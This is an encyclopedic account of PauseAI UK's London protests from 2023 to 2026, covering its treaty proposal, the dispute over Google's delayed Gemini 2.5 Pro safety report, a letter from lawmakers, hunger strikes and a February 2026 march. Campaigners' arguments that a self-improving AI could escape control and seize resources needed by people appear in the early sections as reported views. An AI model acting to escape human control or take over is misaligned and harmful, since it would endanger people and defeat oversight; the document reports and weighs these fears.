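# PauseAI and AI risk protests in London, 2023 to 2026

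## PauseAI UK and its first protests, 2023 to early 2025

PauseAI UK is the British chapter of PauseAI, an international campaign for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Its members think that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Since May 2023 the chapter and its allies have protested in London outside the offices of AI companies, at government departments, in Parliament Square and at the gates of Downing Street. Attendance grew from two people at the first protest to about 300 at a march in February 2026.

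According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, Joep Meindertsma founded the international campaign in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about AI. In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories not to train anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 33,000 people signed the letter, but no company stopped. PauseAI kept the demand for a pause but dropped the six-month limit.

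### What PauseAI wants, and why

The campaign wants every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) describes an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to release a model, and also to begin any training run above a modest size (the suggested figure is one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nobody could train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety. This rule would apply to a system if it has more than 10¹² parameters, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's. An inspector could check the first two conditions in advance, but the third depends on a forecast. The scheme would not cover narrow systems,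 such as software that helps to diagnose cancer from images.

Enforcement depends on hardware, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) takes large numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make. PauseAI would have inspectors track those chips, visit data centres and chip factories and monitor energy use, and it would encourage whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, describes this kind of system as a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power.

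PauseAI concedes that inspecting data centres would eventually stop working as a way to enforce a ban. Better hardware and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training, and the campaign expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model, one far more capable than people, for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore proposes limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and considering whether to hold back progress in chips. This is a much bigger request than asking a handful of companies to wait, but it seems hard to avoid on the campaign's own logic, since PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever learn to control such a system, in which case the ban would have to be permanent.

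The GPT-4 threshold is also out of date, since developers crossed it long ago. By September 2026, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, was asking companies simply "not to develop the next generation of AI" (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has two parts. Miller explained the first to Foot (2023) in *Watch out! The robots are coming*: at some point AI starts to improve itself, each version builds a cleverer one, and progress no longer moves at a human pace. Kabir Kumar, a PauseAI protester whom Rowley (2023) interviewed for *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, explained the second. He thought an intelligence greater than ours would not share our aims and would take the resources people need to live, or create conditions in which they cannot live, such as a nuclear winter to keep its servers cool. Neither part assumes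 that the AI is malicious. The argument depends on whether researchers can solve "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, before someone builds a system so powerful that failure would be irreversible.

The campaigners rely on expert opinion to show how large the risk is. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a press release that June, PauseAI also cited a survey of AI safety researchers whose estimates of the danger averaged 30% but ranged from 2% to 98%. A spread that wide is better evidence of disagreement than of a 30% risk, and people who choose to work on AI safety probably worry more than their colleagues do. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*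 (2024) describes a similar split among three pioneers of deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take the extinction risk seriously, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained of people "exploiting the fear about the technology". PauseAI's case doesn't depend on experts agreeing, because its members argue that governments should err on the side of caution if experts cannot rule out the worst outcome.

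### The British chapter, and why it protests in London

PauseAI UK is a small group run by Miller with a deputy director, Matilda da Rui. Miller is studying for a doctorate at Oxford and has worked in technical AI safety research. He volunteered for two and a half years before he was paid. In 2026 he estimated that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 would turn out fairly reliably when asked.

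Until mid-2026, PauseAI Global, the international body, funded the chapter. National chapters now have to raise their own money, and in June 2026 Miller estimated that his needs about £100,000 a year. In an appeal to donors the same year, PauseAI UK reported that it had enough money for about three months of minimal spending and had raised about £13,000 in two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 a year, less than Miller's estimate.

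London gives a campaign of this size an unusual number of targets close together. Google DeepMind has its headquarters at King's Cross, and OpenAI and Meta have offices near enough that a single walk can take in all three companies, as PauseAI (2026) described after the February 2026 march. Parliament and the ministries are a few kilometres to the south. Since late 2023 Britain has also had a government body that tests advanced models, the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Miller has cited the institute's size to argue that Britain ought to lead.

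PauseAI acknowledges in its proposal that nearly all the leading AI companies are American. A British pause would bind DeepMind and little else. Protests in London can therefore bring about a global pause only indirectly, by influencing British diplomacy or by embarrassing companies that answer to shareholders and regulators elsewhere.

### King's Cross and UCL, May 2023

Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student at University College London (UCL), organised the first protest. PauseAI (2023) published a plan beforehand for two sessions outside Google DeepMind, at lunchtime on Friday 19 May and on the evening of Monday 22 May. Over the weekend between them, campaigners would recruit outside a London conference of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with the money and time available and in which worry about AI is common. Stewart hoped for up to 30 people. Everything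 was to be lawful, and the tone was to be "even humorous rather than confrontational and disruptive".

Miller, then a 23-year-old research engineer, later recalled being the only other person who came. Foot reported in the *Camden New Journal* that week that the pair were in Handyside Street with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. They stressed that DeepMind was not their only target. Stewart told him that AI was "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change", and also raised lost jobs, polarisation and social media addiction. Miller said that experts had also been the first to raise the alarm about climate change, and that the public had followed. Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind and instead printed a passage from its website about responsible development.

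The newspaper described this as the first demonstration of its kind. PauseAI's own history says the first was a protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, but the campaign's list of past protests dates that protest to 23 May, four days after the first London session.

On 24 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in a 985-seat hall at UCL. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (Kahn, 2023) describes about half a dozen young men beside the queue with signs telling OpenAI to give up on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most mental tasks. One of them accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. They wanted a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment, which was almost exactly PauseAI's demand. Stewart had helped to organise this protest too, but he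 told Kahn that his group had no affiliation with PauseAI, and PauseAI lists the event as "not officially PauseAI". He had therefore protested both with PauseAI and separately from it within a week. The campaign was only weeks old, and its boundaries were probably still loose.

Altman did stop to argue with protesters during that visit. Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), citing the *Guardian*, reports that students protested at his talk to an Oxford University business society. One asked him why anyone should take the risk if they both thought AGI could be dangerous. Altman agreed that a race was bad, but said safety could come only through "capability progress", meaning building stronger systems and learning how they work. VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023) places a talk for the Oxford Guild Business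 Society at a London hotel on 23 May, so this was most likely a separate protest, the day before the one at UCL.

The exchange addresses the real disagreement more directly than most of what followed. PauseAI wants developers to solve alignment first. Altman's reply has some merit, because certain faults may appear only in capable systems, but it gives no condition under which a developer would stop.

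### Protests aimed at government, June 2023 to February 2025

The campaign soon turned to the government. On 7 June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced that Britain would host the first international AI Safety Summit that autumn, and PauseAI lists a protest in Parliament Square for the following day. On 29 June it called supporters to the Office for AI, a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in Parliament Street. Sunak had just put Ian Hogarth in charge of an AI safety taskforce with £100 million of public money, and announced that it would also "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". PauseAI pointed out that Hogarth had written a *Financial Times* article earlier that year headlined "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". It asked Sunak to pause AI development in Britain before the summit, as an example to others.

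Two weeks later, on 13 July, PauseAI (2023) called a protest outside the Foreign Office to ask the UN Security Council for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. The Council was about to hold its first meeting on AI, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. PauseAI's members argued that governments compete just as companies do, so only a treaty would work. They returned on 18 July while the Council was meeting, and PauseAI (2023) posted about the protest that day. The June and July demands are consistent only if one country's pause would persuade its rivals to follow, and PauseAI offered no evidence that it would.

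The campaign planned its "biggest protest yet" in Parliament Square for Saturday 21 October, less than two weeks before the summit. The day before, campaigners complained in a notice, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, that politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies, who would push for policies in their own interest. Foot (2023) previewed the protest in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, reporting Stewart's fears of disinformation, AI in criminal sentencing, cheap mass surveillance by governments and an AI takeover. Stewart said ministers seemed to take the matter seriously compared with other governments, but that a protester's job was to tell them it was not enough. The article also included a statement from a technology minister, Paul Scully, praising the government's AI Standards Hub. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, later reported that the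 international protests had gone ahead, without singling out London.

The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, outside London. PauseAI (2023) called for an "immediate and indefinite pause". It asked policymakers to stop companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts. It asked company heads to support a pause in principle. Later protests made this request more specific, asking them to say publicly that they would stop if every other developer also stopped and someone could check. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already said that a pause "would be premature" and that he expected no "hard controls" from the meeting. Rowley, who went to report for the *Islington Tribune*, could not get near the grounds because of fences and road blocks. She found the protesters in the rain, among police on foot, bicycles and horses,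 with placards reading "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". As he left the summit, Sunak said that it was important "not to be alarmist".

About 20 people protested outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 13 May 2024, a week before the next summit, in Seoul. Campaigners in 13 countries protested that day. They wanted governments to halt development of new frontier models and let it resume only after thorough safety tests. At the summit, Google and other companies made voluntary safety promises that were later at issue in PauseAI UK's dispute with DeepMind.

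The London protesters had various motives, according to TIME's interviews. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that companies had lost trust through the way they treated workers and used other people's writing and art. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said her commissions had dried up since ChatGPT appeared, but she came mainly because she feared what later systems might do. Anthony Bailey worried about incentives because he thought the systems that people could most easily lose control of would also make the most money.

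Turnout was no higher nine months later. On Sunday 9 February 2025, just before a summit in Paris, around 20 people met in Parliament Square to call for an "AI Pause Treaty", Jones reported in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. A leaked draft of the summit's statement showed very little progress on safety rules, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend. Miller has since said the crowd was small because he had less time than usual to organise. That is plausible, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the chapter's later claim that its protests double in size every seven months.

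For several of these events the only evidence that anyone turned up comes from the campaign.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Who reports that it took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2 | Foot; Kahn also mentions pickets that week |
| 24 May 2023 | UCL (not officially PauseAI) | about 6 | Kahn |
| 8 June 2023 | Parliament Square | unknown | PauseAI only |
| 29 June 2023 | Office for AI | unknown | PauseAI only |
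| 13 July 2023 | Foreign Office | unknown | PauseAI only |
| 18 July 2023 | Foreign Office | unknown | PauseAI, in a post that day |
| 21 October 2023 | Parliament Square | unknown | Campaign for AI Safety, for the international protests as a whole |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | unknown | Rowley |
| 13 May 2024 | Science department | about 20 | TIME |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square | about 20 | Jones |

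Much of the reporting came from one group of local London newspapers. TIME and *Fortune* each ran a story, and PauseAI notes that *New Scientist* covered Bletchley. None of these accounts includes a reply from a minister or a company to the protesters' demand. Clifford's remark came closest, but he made it before the protest. The lack of replies may be partly because ministers could easily ignore 20 people calling for a worldwide treaty, and the protesters had not yet accused any company of breaking a particular promise.

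## The June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI accused Google of breaking the safety promises it made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Outsiders could check the basis for the accusation, which was that Google had released a new AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report and without explaining who outside the company had tested it.

That Monday evening, protesters gathered near King's Cross station, put Google on trial before a mock judge and jury, and marched chanting to DeepMind's offices. Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, writes that the trial took place on DeepMind's doorstep in Handyside Street, where two people had stood with a banner in May 2023. Turnout reports range from a few dozen to more than 60. PauseAI had expected over 100, but this was probably still its largest London protest up to then, since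 the earlier crowds with known counts were no bigger than about 20.

The date helped turnout, because the protest coincided with PauseCon, PauseAI's first international conference, which brought about 60 volunteers to London for training. Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress on AI, told Loubser he had flown in from Philadelphia. Conference-goers may have made up much of the crowd, so the turnout is weak evidence that support in London had tripled since February.

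Several protesters talked about far more than a missing report. Bergman warned that AI would kill everyone unless governments regulated it, and Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, talked about law graduates struggling to find work. The headline of a Business Insider report, which survives in Briefly's *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*, included the complaint that AI companies are "less regulated than sandwich shops". The formal demands were much narrower. PauseAI asked Google to:

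- accept that a model is "deployed" once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
- state for each model which government agencies and independent groups tested it, and when.

A company could agree to all of this and keep building stronger models. PauseAI still described a moratorium as its ultimate goal, but it was now also asking for something that people who did not want a pause could support.

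### What Google promised in Seoul

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appeared on 21 May 2024, with Google among the first 16 signatories. The commitments are voluntary. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text, and four passages matter here:

- Under paragraph I, companies assess risks throughout a model's life, including "before deploying that model or system". They should also consider the results of tests by their own staff and by outsiders "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments.
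- Under paragraph VII, they "provide public transparency" about how they do this, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including home governments, "as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.
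- In the preamble, they commit to current best practice. This includes "internal and external red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and public reporting of what models can and cannot do.

A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. AISI could count only as an independent evaluator or as one of the "other bodies" that a home government considers appropriate. The text sets no deadline for publishing anything and does not define "deploy". No company promised that outsiders would test every model before its release.

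PauseAI at first overstated Google's pledge on external testing. On its sign-up page, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, it originally wrote that Google had promised testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release". It later changed this to say that Google would "consider results from independent third-party evaluators as appropriate", which is close to the official text. The campaign also stopped asking for external testing before release and instead asked for timely reports on whatever testing Google did. It qualified its accusation that Google had violated two other sets of promises, made to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct, by adding "at least in spirit". These were proper corrections, but the stronger claim about testing had already spread. Foot attributed it to PauseAI in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* three days before the protest.

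### From release to safety report

Two *Fortune* journalists, Nolan and Kahn, did much of the early reporting. They asked Google about the missing document for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) and covered its late release in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). PauseAI's timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, draws partly on their work. Google gave its own account in the model card, which describes the model and reports test results, and in a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

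| Date in 2025 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report | TIME |
| 2 April | Google tells *Fortune* that it tested the model before release and that a model card is "forthcoming" | Nolan and Kahn |
| 3 April | Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is experimental | TIME |
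| 9 April | *Fortune* reports that Google has not answered whether British or American government testers evaluated the model | Nolan and Kahn |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testing | PauseAI |
| 28 April | Google adds 17 pages of test results and a mention of outside testers, whom it does not name | TIME |
| 6 May | Google issues an updated preview, the version on which outside groups focused | *Gemini 2.5* |
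| By late June | Google has published further technical reports, still without naming the testers or saying whether governments took part | PauseAI |

Doshi said Google had already run safety tests on the model. She said the company releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves them and publishes a model card at the full launch. But TIME points out that Google had by then given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

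Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first model card "meager". He suspected Google had released the model before finishing its tests. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate", and said the company would publish a fuller report once per model family.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, reports that the March model reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The model did reach a lower alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

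### Which promises Google broke

Google probably kept its promise to assess risks before deployment, at least in part. It told *Fortune* that it had run "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations" before release. In the model card, however, Google DeepMind lists these separately from its tests for the most severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It also writes that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It is therefore unclear whether Google had finished the severe-risk tests on the new model by 25 March. If it had not, it may have discovered the cyberattack alert only after the public had the model, which would be much more serious than publishing documentation late.

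Whether Google kept this promise depends mostly on what "deployment" means. If an experimental release doesn't count, Google had several more weeks to complete its assessment. If deployment starts when the public can use a model, as PauseAI argues, the assessment had to come before 25 March. PauseAI's definition is better, because testing first is meant to find dangers before people are exposed to them, and calling a release experimental does not reduce their exposure.

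The same definition does little to settle whether Google was transparent enough. The promises to report publicly don't mention deployment or set a date, so Google can reply that it did eventually publish its results. But most people would expect a safety report to come out with the product, and a promise of transparency with no time limit would be worth very little. PauseAI wrote that the late report violated the "spirit" of the commitments, which seems fair, but the wording doesn't support a much stronger claim.

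Google arguably broke its promise on outside testing. According to *Gemini 2.5*, a small set of independent groups had several weeks of "black-box" access, meaning they could prompt the model but not inspect its workings. They concentrated on the 6 May preview. The testing described in the paper covered neither the version Google first released to the public nor the one it eventually launched in full. The phrase "as appropriate" in the promise gives a company a lot of room. Still, Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, and it is difficult to see why outside evaluation would be less appropriate for a model that Google advertised as its most capable yet.

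Google most clearly failed to keep paragraph VIII, the promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. It could have kept the promise by saying that no government had tested the model. Instead it left *Fortune*'s question unanswered in April, and its later documents referred to outside testers without identifying them or saying whether any were public bodies. PauseAI called this an explicit violation. The paragraph has no deadline and doesn't oblige anyone to answer journalists, so a strict reader could dispute this, but Google could have settled the matter in one sentence and took about five months to do so.

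Google did not address any of these points in its response to the PauseAI protest. It gave the same statement to Foot before the protest and to Loubser afterwards, saying that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" and that it continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting as the technology changed.

Other developers also fell short. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Kahn and Nolan note, however, that OpenAI published a safety report for its o3 and o4-mini models when it released them that April. By late August, according to TIME, Elon Musk's xAI had published nothing on the safety of Grok 4, which it had released in July. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had other apparent violations in mind too, but had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

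### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK then took the accusation to politicians. Its volunteers emailed their MPs, asking them to sign an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive. The group published the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) on 29 August with 60 signatories, and the number later rose to 63.

The press called the 63 signatories "UK lawmakers", a broad term that covers 14 members of the House of Commons, 22 peers or bishops, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They come from more than ten parties and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. The 14 MPs are a small share of the 650 in the Commons, but this was far more political support than any earlier PauseAI protest in London had attracted. Some of the signatories also spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that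 December.

The letter repeats the three demands from the protest and relies mainly on paragraph VIII. It does not call for a pause, so a signature suggests concern about Google's openness but not necessarily support for PauseAI's main aim. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. Browne warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat their commitments as optional.

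Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said Google's models went through "rigorous safety checks", some by AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

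That statement left out when the checks took place. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the other outside testers. AISI therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model in March, though it could still have found faults for Google to fix. *Fortune* had also asked in April about testers from the American government, which counts as Google's home government under the commitments, but Google did not mention that government in either of its August statements.

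Even so, this is the best-documented result of the campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had not answered *Fortune*'s question about AISI in the spring, but it answered TIME's as TIME prepared to report the letter. Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, but by early 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for an AI law.

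### AISI's early access to Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next major model on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. This time it gave AISI access before the public release. PauseAI UK has since listed this early access among the events that followed its letter, suggesting that the letter helped bring it about.

The protest may have prompted the change. Less than three months separated the two events, and Google changed the practice that TIME had exposed. But the change has other plausible causes. Google had shared earlier Gemini models with AISI, so its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse in a rushed spring. Bankston and *Fortune* had publicly criticised the company in April, more than two months before the protest. Google and AISI were also expanding their relationship. On 11 December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac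 and Larter, 2025) announced a new research agreement, which the two sides had probably been discussing for some time.

The letter's requests are another reason for doubt, because none of them was for AISI to receive models early. PauseAI UK had asked for a definition of deployment, a timeline for reports, and the names and dates of outside testing. If the letter had influenced Google much, one would expect more progress on those requests. It may have added to the pressure on the company, but neither Google nor AISI has said anything linking it to the decision on Gemini 3 Pro.

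Isaac and Larter, who both work at Google DeepMind, write that the company has worked with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". They do not mention the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the questioner treated the early access to Gemini 3 as fact and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also given early access. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing of leading systems "before and after deployment", and AISI advertises its pre-deployment access to leading models. These general descriptions do not show which companies give early access every time.

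Google reported more about outside testing for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month as the model, says that outside findings informed the company's decision on whether the model had reached a critical capability level, and it summarises some of those findings. Outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained people seeking chemical or biological information, but that it gave untrained people little help and sometimes hindered them. They tested a "similar earlier version", and Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable.

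The company also tied its full set of severe-risk tests to the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. This is closer to PauseAI's definition, although people could still dispute whether the phrase covers experimental releases. The report does not name the testers. The blogger thezvi complained that if they had been named, they could at least have confirmed Google's basic account. Three weeks later, Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but did not say which of them had tested what, or when.

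A similar dispute arose in early 2026, when Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that spends longer on hard problems. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked why such a large jump in ability had come without a safety report. Google said the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them shortly. As in the argument over "experimental" models a year earlier, Google decided for itself whether a release needed a report.

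Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework commits the company to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". Unless a law requires outside testing, Google still decides when it is appropriate, as it did under the Seoul commitments.

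## The 2025 hunger strike and the February 2026 march past OpenAI, Meta and Google

PauseAI UK's complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned promises Google had already made. The campaign also wanted the heads of all the leading AI companies to make a new promise, to support what it calls a "pause in principle". A hunger striker outside Google DeepMind asked for something very similar in September 2025, and PauseAI UK made this promise the formal demand of a march through King's Cross in February 2026.

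### What company heads would be promising

On its sign-up page for the march, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to say publicly that they would support a pause on two conditions. Every other developer would have to pause at the same time, and independent auditors would have to monitor each company's and country's compliance with an international treaty. PauseAI saw this statement as the first step towards the treaty, and making it would not require a company to pause immediately.

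The case for such a modest request starts from the usual excuse for racing, that a less careful rival would take the lead if any one company stopped. If all the company heads said they would stop together, that excuse would be weaker, and a government considering a treaty would know that its own AI industry had accepted the idea. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) quotes the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi as saying that if enough leaders made the statement publicly, "you get global coordination around a pause". Trazzi's argument skips several steps, since governments would still have to negotiate and enforce the treaty. The demand is at least easy to understand. The writer Robin Sloan joined a protest by another campaign, Stop the AI Race, which asks company heads for almost the same commitment, and was impressed that the movement had an actual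 objective that someone could conceivably meet.

The main objection is that a company can make the promise and carry on building, because one holdout anywhere in the world releases everyone else from it. The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon.

How much this matters depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes them as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on even when the other stops, so a promise is worthless without the auditors. But if a company head would sincerely prefer to stop once everyone else had stopped, the problem is not knowing whether the others feel the same way, and public statements could help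 with that. Outsiders can't tell which description fits, and it may vary from company to company.

### The hunger strike outside Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had founded Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* describes Stop AI as a campaign to ban superintelligence permanently. Within days Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, started his own strike in support, outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in Pancras Square. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. The men acted as individuals, and PauseAI UK did not organise the strike.

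On Thursday 11 September, about a week into his hunger strike, Trazzi announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Sheremet was still fasting that Saturday, about a week into his strike, when the newspaper listened in on a video call in which Reichstadter coached him on nutrition.

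Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. Trazzi asked for less. He told Business Insider that his "only ask" was for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. The Standard instead reported the demand as a halt to development. The difference matters because a company that stopped releasing models could still train stronger ones in private, and an AI might escape control before anyone released it. On his fourth day without food, Trazzi said in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025) that he feared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to having dangerous capabilities.

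DeepMind did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked for comment. Trazzi has since said that some DeepMind employees supported the strike, though that is only his account. Sheremet pointed out in his statement that Hassabis had signed the 2023 declaration on the risk of extinction from AI, so the strikers were asking him to act on a danger he had already acknowledged.

### Hassabis's answer at Davos

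Four months later Hassabis came close to saying what Trazzi had wanted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. He described his long-standing wish for an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where scientists would take the final steps to AGI together.

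He also attached conditions. *Hassabis on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

PauseAI counted this as a victory. "So one down, two to go!" it wrote on the sign-up page, meaning that only the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were left. His answer, "I think so," was a public yes to the central question, but a more tentative one than PauseAI made it sound. Chang's question was also about a pause to let regulation catch up, which might take a few years, while PauseAI wants one that lasts until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely.

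There is no good evidence that the protests influenced Hassabis's answer to Chang. PauseAI notes on its page that the answer came two years after the campaign first asked for a pause in principle, but Hassabis presented it as something he had always hoped for. He has said he refused to sign the 2023 open letter because a pause by the signatories alone would be useless and nobody would have monitored it. PauseAI's two conditions address both objections, so he could have agreed with Chang without changing his mind. The hunger strike may have made a journalist more likely to ask, but nobody has shown that it did.

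Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was also at Davos, agreed that a slower pace would be better for the world. But he said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", and neither man offered to slow down alone.

### The march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK organised its next big protest with Pull the Plug, another British campaign. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Pull the Plug opposes the harms that AI is already causing. It wants citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lot, to make legally binding decisions about AI development. PauseAI UK worries mainly about a future catastrophe, and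 campaigners with these two concerns have usually campaigned separately.

An earlier version of PauseAI's sign-up page called the event the "AI Safety March". It was renamed the "March Against the Machines", which suited both groups better and is also the name of a march in December 2026. The other partners included Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise, which Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) names as a co-organiser.

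The marchers gathered at OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road on a Saturday, walked down the hill to King's Cross and stopped for speeches at Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI had promised a lawful march planned with the police, but the march still held up traffic. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, published in the *Spectator*, Evans (2026) describes a number 73 bus crawling behind the crowd, three blocked lanes near Euston Road and an ambulance stuck for a few minutes with its siren on. Security guards formed a line across Meta's entrance. Few employees can have been watching, because the offices were closed, as another marcher complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*.

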